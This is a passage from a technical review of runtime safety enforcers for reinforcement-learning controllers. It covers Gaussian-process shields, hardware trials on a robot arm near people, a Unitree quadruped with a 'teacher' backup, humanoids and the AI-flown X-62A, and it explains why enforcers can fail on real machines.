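A Gaussian process's standard deviation can also stay small after the dynamics change. With a fixed kernel and noise level, it depends on where the measurements were taken, not on the measured values. After many stops from 10 m/s on a dry road, the standard deviation at that speed remains small even if the latest stop, on a wet road, contradicts them. The barrier functions of Cheng and colleagues and the shield of Goodall and Belardinelli both depend on this standard deviation. Retraining the kernel may eventually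 increase the standard deviation, but even then the backup controller's safe set may no longer be valid on the wet road.

The confidence limits for robust and linear Markov decision processes assume that the old and new samples come from the same system. If the dynamics change after certification, the certificate no longer applies to the machine. The tests used by Fisac and colleagues and by Fulton and Platzer can detect the change, but this helps only if the machine still has enough safety margin to respond.

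A fixed worst-case bound needs no new data as long as the change stays within it. The enforcer that assumes at least 2 m/s² of braking keeps the vehicle safe when rain reduces B from 4 to 3. On ice with B = 1, the vehicle would need 65.8 metres to accelerate safely, but this enforcer would let it accelerate with only 35.5 metres.

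## Does enforcement hold up on real machines?

Hardware trials can show whether an enforcer's assumptions hold for a real machine, and whether the machine's sensors and computers are good enough. The most convincing results come from a robot arm, which can stop whenever it needs to. For machines that have to keep balancing or flying, the evidence is mainly a few minutes of walking and some test flights with human safety pilots.

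### Three meanings of "safe"

Suppose the vehicle makes 100 trips towards the obstacle under an enforcer and never hits it. An engineer who calls it safe could mean any of the following:

- No crash happened in these 100 trips.
- With 95 percent confidence, fewer than 3 percent of trips end in a crash. This holds only if future trips resemble the tested ones.
- The vehicle can't crash if the brakes deliver at least 4 m/s² and the sensors are accurate. This claim needs a proof instead of trips.

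In simulations, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* compared a valid filter with one that relied on an imperfect learned estimate of danger. The valid filter allowed no safety violations, while the other allowed some, though far fewer than occurred without a filter. A short enough trial would have shown no violations with either filter.

The number of interventions also matters, because a trial without violations doesn't show that the enforcer works if the learner never proposed a dangerous action.

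### A robot arm among people

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, tested an enforcer on an arm that worked within reach of a person. The arm had to sort blocks while the person took other blocks from the same table, take a block from the person's hand, and put a fork with food into a mouth (in the measured runs, a hole in a printed face). Its policies had learned by imitating 50 human demonstrations per task, not by reinforcement learning, and they didn't change during the trial. The safety proof covers any policy, but the trial can't show how well an enforcer works with a learner that is still exploring.

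The policy plans several movements at once. A thousand times per second, the enforcer checks the next part of this plan followed by a complete stop. It calculates all the space the arm might occupy during that time and all the space the person might reach. If the result is acceptable, the arm continues. If not, the arm carries out the last stop that the enforcer approved. As with Bastani's shield, a verified fallback is therefore always available.

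The calculation needs limits on how people move. Suppose a sensor locates a hand to within 1 centimetre, and the designer assumes that hands move no faster than 2 m/s. A tenth of a second later, the hand may be anywhere within 21 centimetres of the measured position.

Römer and colleagues based their safety rules on ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for robots that work alongside people. Under its rules for speed and separation monitoring, which applied to the sorting task, the robot must be at a complete stop whenever a collision could occur. Under its rules for power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person, but only with too little energy to cause pain or injury. The limit was 0.265 joules for a hand that can move away, 0.014 joules for a hand that might get clamped, and 0.001 joules for the fork, because it might hit an eye. A one-kilogram object moving at only 4.5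 centimetres per second has 0.001 joules of kinetic energy.

The researchers ran each combination of task and policy 30 times with the enforcer and 30 times without it. One policy was a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

| Task | Success without enforcer | Success with enforcer | Time in violation without enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
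| Sorting | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Taking a block from a hand | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| The same, with a vision-language-action model | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Feeding | 63% | 63% | 85% |

The arm broke no rule in any of the 120 runs with the enforcer, but broke a rule in every run without it. In the sorting task, moving while a collision is possible counts as a violation, so the arm didn't necessarily hit someone in each run without the enforcer. The enforcer must still have intervened often to prevent violations, so the trial did test it.

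This trial supports all three kinds of claim, but to very different degrees. If the runs are independent, 120 runs without a violation show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 2.5 percent of such runs contain one, so a factory doing 100 runs a day might still see two violations daily. The proof gives a much stronger guarantee, because it covers every run in which the measurement errors, the arm's deviations from its planned path and the person's movements stay within the assumed limits. The trial would probably have exposed a badly wrong limit, but not one that people exceed once in 10,000 runs. If the researchers counted violations with the same position measurements that the enforcer used, an error in them could also have gone unnoticed.

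The arm completed 80 percent of the sorting runs when the enforcer corrected it by braking and 43 percent when a barrier-function filter was used, a difference of about three times the sampling error. The enforcer slows the arm but keeps it on its planned path. The policy doesn't receive the arm's speed as an input, so its inputs still look normal when the arm slows. The barrier-function filter pushed the arm aside, often into positions that the demonstrations didn't contain.

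*Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that braking leaves the arm stuck if something permanently blocks the planned path. The paper proposes training the policy on demonstrations that complete the same task along different paths, so that it can continue after a filter has pushed the arm off course.

### A walking robot with a teacher

A legged robot can fall if it stops mid-stride, so its backup controller has to keep it balanced. *Runtime Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested such a backup on a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot, while a reinforcement learner kept training on it. The learner had practised in a simulator at a target speed of 0.6 m/s, but the target on the real robot was 0.35 m/s. The safety rule required the robot to keep its speed within 0.3 m/s of the target and its body within 15 centimetres of the target height.

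Inside these limits, the designers define a smaller region, shaped like an ellipsoid. When the robot leaves it, a controller that they call the teacher takes over:

1. It inserts the latest sensor readings into a simplified linear model of the robot.
2. It picks an intermediate goal χ·s, where s is the robot's current deviation from its target motion and χ is a number between 0 and 1. If the robot is 0.25 m/s too fast and χ is 0.4, the teacher first aims for a speed that is 0.1 m/s too high.
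3. It computes a controller that steers the robot to this goal without breaking the safety rule, and runs it for a fixed number of steps.

The learner then regains control. It also stores the teacher's actions in its memory, so it can learn from them how to recover.

The method builds on Simplex, and Lui Sha worked on both. The researchers object that the fixed backup controller in earlier versions becomes unreliable when the machine differs too much from its model. They tested this on a simulated cart with a pole, adding random disturbances and a level of friction that had not occurred in training. The system left its permitted region with a fixed backup but stayed inside it with the teacher.

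On the real robot, the learner trained for 20 episodes of 15 seconds, or five minutes in total. Cao and colleagues conclude from the first episode that two policies without a teacher couldn't keep the robot safe, even though the policies had trained in a simulator with random delays and varying friction. They switched the teacher off in episode 20 and report that by then the learner could walk safely alone. In further tests, they kicked the robot, pushed it from the side, dropped a load of about 1.8 kilograms on its back and disrupted its computer.

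These tests are demanding, but the evidence consists of plots and videos. The account of the hardware experiments omits how often the teacher intervened. Even if no violation occurred in the 20 episodes, the true rate could be as high as 14 percent of episodes, or one violation every 100 seconds of walking, at 95 percent confidence.

Cao and colleagues also have a proof, but it doesn't cover everything they tested. It assumes that the error of the teacher's model changes with the robot's state at a rate the designer can bound, and that the computer, sensors and mechanical parts work correctly. The test with the disrupted computer violates the second assumption, so the proof doesn't guarantee the robot's good behaviour there. The researchers write that their method tolerates "unknown unknowns", but the designer must know enough about a disturbance to bound its effect for the proof to apply,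 and a hard enough kick could exceed any bound.

*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025), a follow-up by three of the same researchers, acknowledges that the assumption about the model can fail in conditions such as a snow squall. It adds a mechanism that estimates the model's error during operation and tries to compensate for it, but like Fulton and Platzer's model monitor, this mechanism may react too late.

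The follow-up and an earlier paper, *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024), both used 15-second episodes and the same target speed on a real quadruped. The three papers therefore shouldn't count as three independent trials.

Mao and colleagues measured what the learner contributes in a simulation of rough and icy ground. The teacher alone completed the course in 55.5 seconds and used 26.8 kilojoules. With a trained learner, it took 45.3 seconds and used 21.7 kilojoules, almost a fifth less of both. They report only one result per method, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

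### Humanoid robots

In the hardware trials in *CBF-RL*, a Unitree G1 humanoid ran without the filter used in training, so the trials didn't test enforcement. Yang and colleagues explain that noisy estimates of the robot's state make such a filter hard to use on hardware, and that humanoids have little computing time to spare.

The robot avoided obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed stairs with steps 30 centimetres high, while a policy trained without the barrier function stumbled on them. The researchers don't report how many times they tried each task.

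*FAITH* (2026) describes a G1 that did run with a filter, in this case a learned one. The robot recovered from a light push without touching boxes placed around it. If the filter finds no safe action, it is designed to select the one with the least predicted harm, which is sensible for a robot that is already falling. But the researchers state that their hardware tests produced no safety statistics and that learning errors leave the controller without a formal guarantee. The demonstration therefore shows only that the robot avoided the boxes on that occasion.

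### Learned pilots

Learned controllers have flown the US Air Force's X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the controllers learned to dogfight in billions of simulations. Real flights began in December 2022, and the aircraft completed 21 missions before its first dogfights.

In September 2023, the AI-controlled X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16 for two weeks. An officer quoted by DefenseScoop (2024) said the aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet in nose-to-nose engagements at 1,200 miles per hour. At that speed, an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds.

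The Air Force describes its human safeguard more clearly than any other. Safety pilots on board could switch off the learned controller, and Edwards Air Force Base reports that they never had to during the dogfights. FlightGlobal reports that neither Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, nor the safety pilot touched the controls on a later flight in May 2024.

Breaking Defense (2024) mentions other fail-safes without describing them. It also cites a video in which DARPA, the US defence research agency, says the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight.

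These reports support the claim that nobody observed a violation, but they don't give the number of engagements needed to calculate a failure rate. The safety pilots never had to intervene, so the dogfights don't show whether a pilot with about a second to react would have done so in time. The flights also tested several versions of the software. DefenseScoop reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, and Breaking Defense says engineers sometimes produced a new version within a day.

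Flight tests are still necessary because simulation doesn't capture everything. After the first flights, DARPA (2023) reported no major issues but some differences from the simulated results. Brat and Pai describe their recommendations as preliminary in the title of their 2023 NASA report on runtime assurance, which Mao and colleagues cite on automatic enforcers in aircraft.

None of these trials took place on a public road or in an industrial plant, and the results don't transfer easily to those settings. Römer and colleagues' enforcer only has to track one person at a table. A car travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 4 m/s² needs 112.5 metres to stop, so its enforcer has to detect every relevant obstacle from at least that far away.

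### Why an enforcer can fail on hardware

Errors in the estimated state affect every enforcer but can be especially troublesome for barrier functions. Suppose the vehicle is moving at 10 m/s with a margin of one metre, and κ is 10. The barrier condition then caps its acceleration at zero. If the measured gap fluctuates by half a metre in either direction, the cap jumps between −2 and +2 m/s². These jumps would be unpleasant for a car's passengers and could make a humanoid lose its balance. A smaller κ reduces them but makes the enforcer intervene earlier.

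A good estimate doesn't prevent a danger that the safety rule leaves out. The rule for the A1 robot covers its speed and height, so the robot could walk into a wall at 0.35 m/s without violating the rule before impact. For the simulated course, Mao and colleagues added a separate navigation module to avoid obstacles. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the early dogfighting controllers had not yet learned any safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the aircraft, when they won all five simulated fights against human pilots.

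The backup controller may also be too weak. Goodall and Belardinelli's simulated one-legged robot never moved under its learner's control because its backup could recover from so few states. On Mao and colleagues' simulated course, a robot fell with one earlier kind of backup and hit an obstacle with another. The teacher avoids some of these failures by computing a new controller each time. But if its intermediate goal lies outside the learner's region, or if it hands back control too early, it may have to take over repeatedly, which keeps the robot safe but gives the learner little practice.

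The teacher also takes 10 to 40 milliseconds to compute a new controller, a delay that Cao and colleagues consider negligible. But in 40 milliseconds, a push that accelerates the robot at 5 m/s² changes its speed by 0.2 m/s, two thirds of the permitted deviation.

Mao and colleagues therefore make the teacher take over before the robot reaches a safety limit. If the teacher takes over at 60 percent of the limit, the robot's speed can change by another 0.12 m/s before it exceeds the limit. The same push would cause that change in 24 milliseconds. Mao and colleagues have also written a faster program for the calculation.

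Slow sensors cause similar delays. The humanoid in *FAITH* receives 10 laser scans per second but makes 50 decisions, so it bases five decisions in a row on the same scan. Someone walking at 1.5 m/s moves 15 cm between scans. *FAITH* doesn't measure the effect of this delay.

Römer and colleagues' enforcer has more time to spare, since a check takes 0.2 milliseconds on average and a new one is due every millisecond. An occasional check may take longer, though.
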